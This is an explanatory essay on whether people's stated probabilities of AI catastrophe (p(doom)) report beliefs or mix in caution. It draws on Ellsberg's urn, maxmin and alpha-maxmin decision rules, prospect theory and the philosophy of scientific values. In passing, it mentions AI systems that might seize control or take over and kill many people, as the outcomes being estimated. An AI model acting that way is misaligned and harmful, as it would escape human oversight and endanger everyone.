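# Do stated probabilities of AI catastrophe report beliefs or mix in caution?

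## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe is taken to mean

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term started in online communities devoted to careful reasoning and reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers began to warn publicly about AI. Listeners usually take the number as a report of belief. They assume a researcher who says 10% thinks catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one marked ticket from a box of ten.

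P(doom) can also be read as partly a weight for making decisions and only partly a degree of belief. Many people who think about the question have no single probability in mind, only a range of numbers that all seem credible. When asked for one number, they may pick it from the pessimistic or optimistic end of that range because of what they think is at stake.

### A point, a range and a bound

In *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on threats to humanity's future, the Australian philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from AI over the next hundred years at about 10%. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that year, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he built the figure from about a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future, which multiply to 10%. In the caption to the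 book's table of risks, quoted in MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023, Rob Wiblin asked Jan Leike for his p(doom). Leike, who then led work at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that the question was not very useful because his answer would depend more on his mood than on any property of the world. Wiblin then offered his own guess, more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike said he would probably give that range too. Lists of p(doom) estimates now show "10–90%" beside Leike's name without mentioning his reluctance.

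Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave only a lower bound. When his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning in September 2026, Hubinger backed him on X. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger as writing that AI "could kill all humans" and adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Someone who privately thinks the probability is 12% could say this, as could someone who thinks it is 60%, or someone who has no number in mind and is sure only that 10% would be too low.

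### Credences, ranges and weights

Decision theorists call a degree of belief in a claim a credence, and measure it from 0 to 100%. A person's credal range is the interval of probabilities, from lowest to highest, that they find credible for an event. For AI catastrophe, the high end is the pessimistic one. If Leike meant his answer literally, his credal range ran from 10% to 90%.

Someone can have a range of estimates and still arrive at one credence. Ord said that his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was spread over a broad range, and that he took the average. To do this, he needs some idea of how much to trust each number. If he trusts 2% and 18% equally and they are the only candidates, the average is 10%, an ordinary credence that he can report and act on. Someone who cannot say how far to trust 2% against 18% has no average to report. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner,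 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, coming close to describing this condition when he said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Risk and ambiguity differ in the same way. A person faces risk when they know the probabilities, as with a fair die, and ambiguity when they are unsure what the probabilities are. A decision weight is how much an outcome counts in a choice. In textbook theory it equals the person's credence in the outcome, but the two can differ, and the standard demonstration uses an urn of coloured balls.

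### Ellsberg's urn

The American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described the problem in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. In the version on EconPort, an economics teaching site, a player bets on the color of one drawn ball and wins $100 if correct. The player chooses first between red and black, and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow".

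| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | red | exactly 1/3 |
| Black | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | not black | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | not red | exactly 2/3 |

Many people choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. Each choice looks sensible alone, because the chosen bet has a known chance of winning. But if the player always takes the bet more likely to win, no single credence in black fits both choices. Call that credence *b*. Choosing red over black means that *b* is less than 1/3. Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" means that 2/3 is greater than 1 − *b*, so *b* is greater than 1/3. Risk aversion about money cannot explain the pattern either, because every bet pays the same prize.

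Economists call this preference for known chances ambiguity aversion. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that the behaviour is "deliberate and orderly", but that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximate ones. A person who follows the Savage axioms, which are rules of consistent choice, acts as if he or she had one probability for each event.

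Given this order, the player acts as if black had a chance below one third when a black ball would win the prize, and above one third when it would lose the prize. The player learned nothing about the urn between the two choices. The decision weight on black changed because black went from winning the prize to losing it, and in both cases the weight differs from one third in the direction unfavourable to the player. The size of the difference depends on the player's decision rule.

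### The hypothesis

Applied to AI, the idea is that a person has a credal range for catastrophe and no settled way to average it. When asked for one number, the person gives one from inside the range, and which one depends on how good or bad they take the outcomes to be.

A person's range for the probability of AI catastrophe might run from 2% to 30%. In the pessimistic version, this person thinks mainly about how terrible a catastrophe would be and answers 25%. In the optimistic version, the same person thinks mainly about other things, such as the cures that a needless halt to AI would delay or the harm a false alarm would do, and answers 3%. The evidence and the range are the same in both cases, so a report of pure belief would not change. It would also give the same number to two events that rested on identical evidence, even if one was a disaster and the other made no difference to anybody.

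Caution can push a stated probability of AI catastrophe up or down, depending on which mistake the speaker wants to avoid. It may lower some numbers, although discussion of p(doom) tends to suspect it in the high ones. Ord described a habit, which he associates with traditional science, of starting from a tiny probability and putting the onus on whoever claims that something radical could happen. He thought that this sceptical stance might do "some kind of instrumental work", for instance by guarding against false positives, but said that it is "not how rationality behaves". If he is right, some people who say 1% are applying a rule about the burden of proof rather than reporting a belief.

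However, uncertainty can also raise an estimate without any added caution. Ord knew of no mechanism by which climate change could destroy civilisation, but he put the existential risk from it at about one in a thousand, mainly because the models might be missing something. When the best model gives a probability near zero, doubt about the model almost has to raise the estimate. This is ordinary reasoning about belief and doesn't require concern about the stakes. The same kind of doubt lowers a very high estimate. Ord accepted that someone who has no idea what AI will look like can hardly claim a 90% risk.

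Ellsberg's urn puzzle also may not carry over to p(doom), because it concerns choices between bets, and a player who avoids the black bet has not said how probable black is. A person might act on the high end of a range of probabilities and still give the middle when a journalist asks. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether stated probabilities of AI catastrophe mix in caution, so applying the urn result to them is conjecture for now.

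The speakers' own remarks give little support to the idea that they mix caution into their numbers. Ord explained his number as an average. He also said that a 2% risk would call for much the same actions as a 10% risk, and Wiblin said that where the truth lay between 10% and 90% hardly affected his day-to-day decisions. People who believe this have little practical reason to prefer one end of their range when deciding what to do themselves, though they might still care what their listeners do with the number. Leike's remark about his mood suggests another possibility, that the number varies within the range for reasons unrelated to the stakes.

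### Lies, different dooms and honest mistakes

Three other explanations of odd or scattered p(doom) figures are easy to confuse with this one.

One explanation is that people lie, stating a number that differs from their credence. According to Axios, critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. Coxon alleged that executives and senior researchers instead soften their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. A gap between private and public numbers would show that these insiders lied if each has a single credence, but it proves less if they have ranges. Someone with a range of 5% to 40% could say 10% to a reporter and 30% to a friend and find both figures credible. The economist Tim Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that people also make predictions as small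 talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and that some prophecies "are not attempts to predict the future at all". The hypothesis about ranges is narrower, since it requires the speaker to find the stated number credible.

People also mean different things by "doom". Scribner notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The three statements at the start of this section differ in both outcome and time frame. Hubinger spoke of the death of all humans within ten years. Wiblin asked Leike about "a very bad outcome" and set no date. Ord meant the destruction of humanity's long-term potential within a century, which he calls an existential catastrophe, and he said he was not claiming that AI would kill everyone. MichaelA still could not tell whether Ord's 10% covered only AI systems that seize control,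 or also obedient systems used by malicious people.

The conditions attached to an estimate matter as much as the definition of catastrophe. If Wiblin had asked Ord for the risk given that smarter-than-human AI arrives this century, the same beliefs would have produced 20%. In a single interview that Fortune (2023) reported, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment work at OpenAI, gave up to a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level and a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. The second event is narrower, which can explain the gap without any shift between optimism and pessimism. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, warns against comparing such figures directly for this reason. Differences between people's figures could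 be evidence about which point in their range they report only if the differences remain when everyone answers about the same event, over the same period and under the same conditions.

The remaining possibility is that the person has one precise credence, reports it faithfully and is wrong. Forecasters usually discover this kind of error by comparing predictions with outcomes, but Harford points out that setting a deadline and waiting is an unsatisfactory method when the prediction is that everyone will die. Even that comparison would not distinguish error from caution, because people whose precise credences are too high would produce the same inflated numbers as people who each report the high end of a sensible range. The two groups differ in how they should respond to changes. New evidence should correct the first group, while the second group's answers should also shift when the stakes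 change and the evidence does not.

### Why the difference matters

Two people who have read the same research, and who both find anything from 2% to 30% credible, could tell a reporter 3% and 25% simply because they differ over which error would be worse. A listener would wrongly conclude that they disagree about AI. Two people who both say 10% may also hold very different views, if one is quoting the top of a range from 1% to 10% and the other the bottom of a range from 10% to 60%. Almost nobody outside the field hears the range. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI company a p(doom) of 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty", while the public hears it the way it would hear Boeing's head of safety give the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Politicians already act on such figures. Soon after Hubinger's post,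 according to the British radio station Gaydio, the politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI.

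## Worst-case decision rules and the number each implies

Someone who finds a range of probabilities credible still has to choose between options. The most cautious rule is maxmin. A person who follows it works out how good each option would be on average under every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose lowest average is highest.

On Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, the maxmin rule produces the pair of choices that no single credence could explain. A bet on black has between a 0 and 2/3 chance of winning. A maxmin player treats that chance as 0 and so prefers to bet on red, which has a 1/3 chance. The player treats the chance of "red or yellow" as 1/3, its lowest possible value, and so prefers "black or yellow", which has a 2/3 chance.

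### Maxmin and alpha-maxmin

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1986) gave the rule its standard form in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper later published in 1989. They start from another of Ellsberg's puzzles, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with the known mix, and again no single credence fits their choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler propose that the player knows too little about the unknown urn to settle on one probability, so considers several and judges each bet by the least favourable.

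Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's choices fit the maxmin rule exactly when they meet a short list of conditions. Most of these are ordinary requirements of consistency. Uncertainty aversion is the condition that adds caution. It requires that if a person likes two options equally, a blend of the two is at least as good as either. For example, a player facing the unknown urn could toss a fair coin to decide which colour to back. This makes the chance of winning exactly one half, whatever the mix of balls, which appeals to a person who dislikes ambiguity. The theorem also shows that if someone's choices meet the conditions, only one closed, convex set of probabilities fits all of them.

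Maxmin ignores everything except the worst case. A milder rule goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who proposed scoring an option by a weighted mix of its best and worst outcomes. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces an early account of such rules to a discussion paper from the end of 1951. The modern version, alpha-maxmin, applies the mix to a range of probabilities. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, write the value of an option as

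value = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility)

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. The lowest and highest expected utilities are taken over the person's range of probabilities. Alpha (α) runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the formula is maxmin, and at 0 the person looks only at the best case. In the 90-ball urn, the bet on black is worth (1 − α) × 2/3 under this formula, which is less than red's 1/3 only if alpha is above one half. Ellsberg's typical player, who prefers red, therefore has an alpha above one half, but not necessarily 1.

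### The weight on catastrophe

To apply the formula to AI, let G be the utility of a future without a catastrophe and B the lower utility of a future with one. Let *l* and *h* be the low and high ends of the person's credal range. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, expected utility is

G − p(G − B)

This falls as *p* rises, so the worst case lies at *h* and the best case at *l*. Putting both into the alpha-maxmin formula gives

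α[G − h(G − B)] + (1 − α)[G − l(G − B)] = G − [αh + (1 − α)l](G − B)

The right-hand side has the same form as ordinary expected utility, with the decision weight on catastrophe, αh + (1 − α)l, in place of *p*. Here h and l are the high and low ends of the range. Anyone watching the person choose would think they had a single credence equal to that weight.

If three people all find probabilities from 1% to 30% credible but have different alphas, their weights will differ. An alpha of 1 gives a weight of 30%, an alpha of 0.5 gives the midpoint, 15.5%, and an alpha of 0 gives 1%.

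They can still disagree sharply about policy. Suppose that a pause in AI development would remove the risk but do a tenth as much harm as a catastrophe. The pause is worth having if the weight on catastrophe exceeds 10%, so the people with alphas of 1 and 0.5 want it and the person with an alpha of 0 doesn't. The weight reaches 10% at an alpha of about 0.31.

The less a person knows, the more the weight depends on their attitude. Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow later set out to characterise complete ignorance in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*. If complete ignorance about AI means a range from 0 to 100%, the weight on catastrophe equals alpha itself. A completely ignorant person with an alpha of 0.7 would therefore act as though catastrophe had a 70% chance, and that figure would contain no information about AI.

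### Insurance and prizes

The worst case is at the high end of the range only because catastrophe is the bad outcome. If a person would gain from the event, expected utility rises with *p*, so the worst case moves to the low end and the weight becomes αl + (1 − α)h.

| Alpha | Weight if catastrophe is the bad outcome | Weight if catastrophe pays a prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 0.75 | 22.75% | 8.25% |
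| 0.5 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 0 | 1% | 30% |

Nobody could collect a prize after human extinction, so a smaller disaster makes a better example. Suppose that a contract pays $100 if an AI system causes a blackout next year, and that two maxmin followers both find anything from 1% to 30% credible. One owns a shop and would lose $100 of frozen food in a blackout. Without cover, the shopkeeper's worst expected loss is $30, so the contract is worth up to $30. The other would lose nothing in a blackout and sees only a lottery ticket, whose worst expected payout is $1. (Both care about money in proportion to its amount.)

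The shopkeeper would pay up to $30 for one contract but only $1 for a second, identical one. The first fully covers the frozen food, so the second is only a gamble for the shopkeeper too. The weight therefore depends on a person's whole financial position, and it can change within minutes while their beliefs about blackouts stay the same.

A maxmin follower also undervalues both sides of a bet. The bystander would pay $1 for the contract that pays if the blackout happens and $70 for one that pays if it doesn't, since the chance of no blackout might be as low as 70%. The two prices total $71, although the pair is certain to pay $100. The $29 shortfall matches the range's width of 29 percentage points. Ghirardato and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar pattern, in which Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked 90 pedestrians in Berkeley, California, to price complementary bets on future temperatures,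 each with a $100 prize. The pedestrians offered about $41 on average for the bets on San Francisco and about $25 for those on Istanbul. A different credence about Istanbul's weather could lower the price of one side of the bet but should raise the price of the other.

For p(doom), this means that the stake determines which end of the range is pessimistic. The pessimistic version of the hypothesis assumes that the speaker thinks of catastrophe as a loss to avoid. That assumption is reasonable for human extinction, but the decision rule doesn't include it.

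### Decision weights without ambiguity

Psychologists use "decision weight" in another sense, which has nothing to do with unknown probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, proposed that people distort even the probabilities they know, giving too much weight to small ones and too little to most others. In a later version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured the distortion. They asked 25 graduate students to choose repeatedly between a gamble with stated odds and a series of sure amounts, and fitted the choices with the curve

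w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

Here *p* is the known probability, *w(p)* is its weight and δ sets how strongly the curve bends. At δ = 1 there is no distortion. The median student had a δ of 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains (Tversky and Kahneman use a different letter for gains). For a known 1% chance of a loss, the top of the fraction is about 0.042 and the bottom about 1.05, which gives a weight of about 4%. The same calculation at other probabilities gives these weights:

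| Known probability | Weight on a loss | Weight on a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 6% |
| 10% | 17% | 19% |
| 30% | 33% | 32% |
| 50% | 45% | 42% |
| 90% | 77% | 71% |

Someone who acts as if a 1% risk of catastrophe were 4% may therefore have a precise credence of 1% rather than a range. When the probability is small, an inflated weight is weak evidence of ambiguity aversion. But the curve cannot turn 1% into 30%. It raises a known 10% only to 17% and hardly changes a known 30%.

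The 4% is uncertain. Tversky and Kahneman describe their curve as a reasonably good fit between 5% and 95%, and warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them. Their results also vary at 1%. In hypothetical gambles, the median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a sure loss of $14, or 3.5% of the stake, but a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of only $3, or 1.5%.

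Replacing the loss with a gain helps distinguish the two kinds of weight. In prospect theory, a small probability gets extra weight whether the outcome is a loss or a gain. Prelec notes in *The Probability Weighting Function* that this makes lottery tickets more attractive and rare accidents more frightening. Under maxmin, a catastrophe with a probability range of 1% to 30% gets a weight of 30% if it brings a loss, but only 1% if it pays a prize.

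The comparison is less decisive if people treat likely and unlikely events differently. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) discusses a variant of alpha-maxmin that uses one set of probabilities for the worst case and another for the best. This variant can describe a person who avoids ambiguity when betting on likely events and seeks it when betting on unlikely ones. For an unlikely catastrophe, such a person would lean towards the high end of their probability range whether they stood to lose or gain from it, much as in prospect theory.

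### Whether the range is a belief

Under the hypothesis about p(doom), the credal range is what the person believes and alpha is how cautious they are. Economists disagree over whether the set of probabilities in these theories can represent what a person believes.

Gilboa and Schmeidler describe a player who considers several probabilities possible. But their theorem derives that set of probabilities from the player's choices, partly by assuming that the player dislikes uncertainty. Ghirardato and colleagues object that a set derived this way seems to mix what the player perceives with how the player reacts to it. A wide set might belong to someone who knows little about the urn, or to someone who knows a fair amount and is very wary.

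Alpha-maxmin has a separate parameter, alpha, for caution, but people's choices don't show how much of the weight they put on catastrophe comes from alpha and how much from the range of probabilities they find credible. Suppose Ana finds 1% to 30% credible and has an alpha of 0.75, while Ben finds only 8.25% to 22.75% credible and has an alpha of 1. When catastrophe is a bad outcome, Ana gives it a weight of 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 1%, or 22.75%, and Ben gives it the same weight because 22.75% is the top of his range. If catastrophe paid a prize, both would give it a weight of 8.25%. If they have the same tastes for outcomes, they will therefore make the same choice in every decision that depends on whether the catastrophe happens.

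Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, proved which combinations of range and alpha imply the same choices. Choices reveal whether alpha is above or below one half, but beyond that, a more extreme alpha with a narrower range can imply the same choices as a milder alpha with a wider one. Hartmann (2021), who found conditions on choice that characterise the rule for every alpha except one half, calls this multiplicity inherent in the model. Maxmin is easier to handle because it fixes alpha at 1. Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, shows how bets on an event and on its opposite can recover a maxmin follower's range, and notes that range and alpha cannot be similarly separated under alpha-maxmin. The method therefore requires the researcher to know already that the person follows maxmin.

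The same difficulty makes experimental estimates of alpha hard to interpret. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided tokens among three accounts over 50 rounds. One account had a known one-third chance of paying out, and the other two had unknown chances that added up to two thirds. The best-fitting alphas clustered just above one half, a sign of mild ambiguity aversion. An alpha of 0.55 applied to the range of 1% to 30% would give a weight of about 17%, barely above the midpoint, so these results offer little support for anything as cautious as maxmin. But the estimates depend on the assumption that participants considered every split of the two thirds possible. If a participant with an estimated alpha of 0.55 considered only chances between 30% and about 37% for each unknown account, the same choices would imply an alpha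 of 1, which is maxmin.

The rule explained the choices of 43% of the participants better than a model in which each account has one fixed probability, while that model did better for 45%.

Ghirardato and colleagues tried another way to isolate perception. They argue that if a person prefers one option to another however both are blended with a third, ambiguity plays no part in the comparison. They propose that the set of probabilities under which all such preferences hold represents the person's perception of ambiguity.

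This method has trouble when the number of possible states of the world is finite, as it is here, where the two states are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". In *The [alpha]-MEU model* (2011), Eichberger, Grant and colleagues showed that in such cases an alpha-maxmin follower meets the method's conditions only if alpha is 0 or 1. Applied to Ana's choices, the method would return Ben's range of 8.25% to 22.75% with an alpha of 1. That range would leave out the 1% and 30% that she finds credible, because it would reflect part of her attitude as well as her beliefs.

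Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Someone who notices ambiguity but ignores it when choosing will appear to have one precise probability, while someone who distorts known probabilities, as in prospect theory, will appear to perceive more ambiguity than they do. The researchers accept these limits because they follow the usual practice in decision theory of treating only choices as observable.

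Frick and colleagues drop that restriction by adding a second ranking, which contains only the comparisons that a person finds uncontroversial. They take the idea from *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper that used one set of probabilities to represent both cautious choices and choices that look better under every probability in the set. Suppose that Ana and Ben can each pay $5 to insure against a $100 loss from the catastrophe. Both buy, because their weights are well above 5%. The purchase is uncontroversial for Ben, because every probability in his range exceeds 5%, but not for Ana, whose range includes 1%, at which the policy would cost more than its expected payout. Together, the two rankings determine unique values for the range and alpha. Frick and colleagues suggest that researchers could identify the uncontroversial choices by charging a small fee for the option to revise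 a choice later, which a person who was sure would decline to pay.

*Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019) calls separating alpha from the set a "central sticking point". It enriches the options themselves and can then identify both alpha and the set in most cases. Applied work often avoids this problem. For example, *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) takes the set as an input to the alpha-maxmin formula, so it doesn't have to be inferred from choices.

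The hypothesis about p(doom) needs something similar. If the only evidence of a person's range is how they act, "she reports the high end of her range" has no definite meaning, since Ana's 22.75% is three quarters of the way up one range and at the very top of another. Asking people which probabilities they find credible would supply the range separately. Ord gave a range of this kind when he allowed for a factor of three either way. This would separate belief from caution again, but only if the answers can be trusted. A cautious person might stretch the top of the range they state, just as they might raise a single number, and the stated range may not be the one that guides their choices.

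### From choices to statements

These are all theories of choice. An observer calculates the 30% from how someone who follows maxmin ranks options. As with Ellsberg's urn, that ranking does not determine what probability the person would give a journalist.

A journalist's question also comes with no options or payoffs, so neither end of the range is the worst. Maxmin can explain a stated p(doom) of 30% only if the speaker imagines a decision in which catastrophe is the loss, then reports the weight maxmin gives catastrophe in that decision as a probability. People might do this because, for example, they worry about how listeners will use the number. Paying the speaker for accuracy would change the problem, because the answer itself would then have a payoff.

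## Why caution about acting might enter a stated number

Nobody pays a speaker for an accurate p(doom), but the answer can still have consequences. If the number is too low, listeners may prepare too little for a catastrophe. If it is too high, they may hold up useful research, or stop believing the speaker after a false alarm. A speaker who cares about these results has a reason to compare the two mistakes before answering. This suggests an argument that stated numbers contain caution:

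1. The speaker's belief is a range of probabilities, and the speaker has no settled way to average it.
2. The speaker must answer with one number.
3. The evidence does not favour any number in the range over the others.
4. The speaker therefore chooses by comparing the cost of saying too little with the cost of saying too much.
5. So the number depends on those costs as well as on the evidence.

The conclusion follows if the first four statements are true, but any of them can be false for a particular speaker. The claim that speakers choose by comparing downsides is the weakest of the four.

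### Whether the belief is a range

Experts on a poorly understood subject often cannot justify a precise probability. Parker argues in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* that climate scientists are in this position. She writes that someone would need to know a great deal to defend a probability of 0.38 for a future change in climate rather than 0.37 or 0.39. Scientists are unsure which processes matter most and how to represent clouds, and causes that nobody has thought of may matter too. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no physical equations to start from and no past case to check, so the argument applies at least as strongly to them.

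However, a person can have a precise credence without being able to justify it. Some philosophers think that people ought to have one, because ranges lead to bad decisions. Adam Elga argued in 2010 that no plausible rule tells people how to act on a range. One difficulty arises for the maxmin bystander in the blackout example, who values two opposite contracts at $1 and $70. If a dealer offers the first for $10 and then the second for $75, the bystander refuses both, although buying both would cost $85 and certainly pay $100. Bradley and Steele reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that a person with a range can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

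Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, develops a different answer to Elga, from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Moss suggests that people with a range of credences must identify with a precise one when they face a decision. If so, caution about acting could affect the number they state. Someone deciding whether to quit a job at an AI company might settle on a 25% chance of catastrophe for that decision, partly because of the stakes, and then give the same number to a journalist.

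None of this shows how many people who state a p(doom) have only a range of probabilities. Ord, at least, had a single credence to report, because he averaged his estimates.

### Midpoints and other ways to choose

A speaker in an interview can also refuse to give one number, or can give the range, as Wiblin and Leike did, but a survey form with one box allows neither.

Even then, the speaker could seem to favour neither mistake by giving the middle of the range, but a range has more than one middle. For a range of 1% to 30%, the midpoint is 15.5%. Someone who thinks in multiples might instead choose about 5.5%, which is as many times larger than 1% as it is smaller than 30%. The same method applied to odds (the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) gives about 6.2%. The evidence behind the range does not show which middle is right, and the choice can matter.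 In the earlier example, a pause in AI development was worth having above 10%, so the midpoint would favour a pause and the other two numbers would not.

People could agree to report the ordinary midpoint every time. The speaker's caution would then have no effect on the number, unless it had already widened the range. But a cautious group might prefer the convention that gives 15.5% to the one that gives 5.5%, so worry about the consequences of error could still affect the number through the group's choice of convention. Robert Hudson, who reviews attempts to defend a science free of value judgements, also finds the appeal to convention problematic, and associates it with the philosopher Isaac Levi.

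Someone might choose a number for reasons other than its consequences. Eric Winsberg argued that social values shape climate models wherever the evidence leaves modellers free to choose. Parker replies that practical matters may decide instead. A team might add one process to its model before another because it already has the computer code, or because a leading group has done the same. Similarly, someone might say 10% because it is a round number or because a respected colleague said it. Leike thought his own answer would depend on his mood. These numbers would contain no caution, even though the evidence would not determine them.

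### How the cost of errors selects a number

Suppose that a speaker does choose a number by the harm an error would do. As before, *l* and *h* are the low and high ends of the credal range. Let *r* be the number the speaker reports and *p* the probability that better evidence would support. Overstating *p* does one unit of harm per percentage point, and understating it does *k* units per point. If *k* is not 1, one kind of error does more harm than the other, so the speaker faces an asymmetric loss.

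The speaker doesn't know where in the range *p* lies and wants to keep the largest possible loss as small as possible. The worst understatement happens if *p* is at the high end, and the worst overstatement if *p* is at the low end. Their costs are

k(h − r) and r − l

Raising *r* reduces the first cost and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting k(h − r) = r − l and solving for *r* gives

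r = (kh + l) / (k + 1)

If understating is nine times as bad as overstating and the range is 1% to 30%, a speaker who wants to minimize the largest possible loss would report (9 × 30 + 1) / 10, or 27.1%, which is still below the high end. The largest possible loss is then 26.1 units in either direction, compared with 130.5 units for reporting the midpoint, 15.5%, and 29 units for reporting 30%.

| Cost of understating, relative to overstating (k) | Report for a range of 1% to 30% | Alpha that gives the same number |
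|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27.1% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 22.75% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 15.5% | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 8.25% | 0.25 |
| 1/9 | 3.9% | 0.1 |

The formula matches the alpha-maxmin weight on catastrophe exactly when alpha equals k / (k + 1). A stated 27.1% could therefore come either from someone who strongly dislikes ambiguity or from someone who doesn't mind ambiguity but thinks understating the danger is nine times as bad as overstating it.

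When *k* is below 1, the reported number moves towards the low end of the range. A scientist might be in this position if they fear that a false alarm would lead people to ignore later warnings. For a range of 2% to 30%, the formula gives an answer of 25% when understating is 4.6 times as bad as overstating, and 3% when overstating is 27 times as bad as understating.

These figures assume that harm grows in proportion to the error. If it grows with the square of the error, a speaker with a *k* of 9 reports 22.75% rather than 27.1%.

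In statistics, the minimax rule is to minimise the largest possible loss. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, placed it at the pessimistic end of a continuum of rules. He objected that anyone who follows it acts as if this were the worst of all possible worlds for them. He granted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when.

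The report shifts even without minimax. Suppose a speaker thinks *p* is equally likely to be anywhere from 1% to 30%. The speaker's credence is the average, 15.5%. If understating *p* is nine times as bad as overstating it, raising the report by a point adds one unit of loss when *p* lies below the report and removes nine when *p* lies above it. To minimize the average loss, the speaker should raise the report until *p* is nine times as likely to lie below it as above it, which again happens at 27.1%.

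So someone who is able to average may still change their answer because one error would be worse than the other, and the argument can work without its first premise. But this speaker misreports a credence of 15.5% as 27.1%, whereas a speaker who has only a range has no single credence to misreport.

### Costs of error and dislike of ambiguity

Elke Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, argues that people who must give a single best estimate of an uncertain quantity shift it away from the more serious error. In her example, a mechanic values a vintage Volvo at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800. Weighting the mechanic's estimate at 70% and the uncle's at 30% gives an average of $2,150. A buyer who fears paying too much might put the true price at $2,025, while a seller with the same two estimates might put it at $2,275.

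Ambiguity aversion and concern about the harm from errors can still lead to different numbers when the event is welcome. Suppose someone finds 1% to 30% credible for an AI system curing a disease within ten years. With an alpha of 0.9, alpha-maxmin gives the cure a weight of only 3.9%, because the low end is now the pessimistic end. Weber suggests that understating the probability is often the worse mistake for good outcomes too, since people who expect too little may miss the chance to bring the outcome about. Someone trying to avoid understatement would state a high probability for the cure as well as for a catastrophe.

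Weber adds that the losses from the two errors can also be equal, in which case her theory predicts no shift, or reversed, in which case it predicts the opposite shift. She cites studies in which people who judged probabilities directly showed little distortion, so these losses may affect people's choices more than the probabilities they state.

The formula also assumes that *p* has a correct value that the speaker can miss. Parker denies this for the climate, where she thinks current knowledge supports no single probability. Better evidence might one day support a single number for p(doom), or it might still leave a range. If a range remains, a speaker can still worry about misleading people, but the harm would depend on what listeners do with the number and need not grow with each percentage point.

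### Rudner and Jeffrey on probabilities

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can make claims without weighing the consequences of being wrong. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

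Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid the problem by stating how probable a hypothesis is and letting others decide whether that is probable enough. In his view, a scientist who says that the probability is *p* is accepting the hypothesis that it is *p*, and accepting any hypothesis means weighing how serious an error would be.

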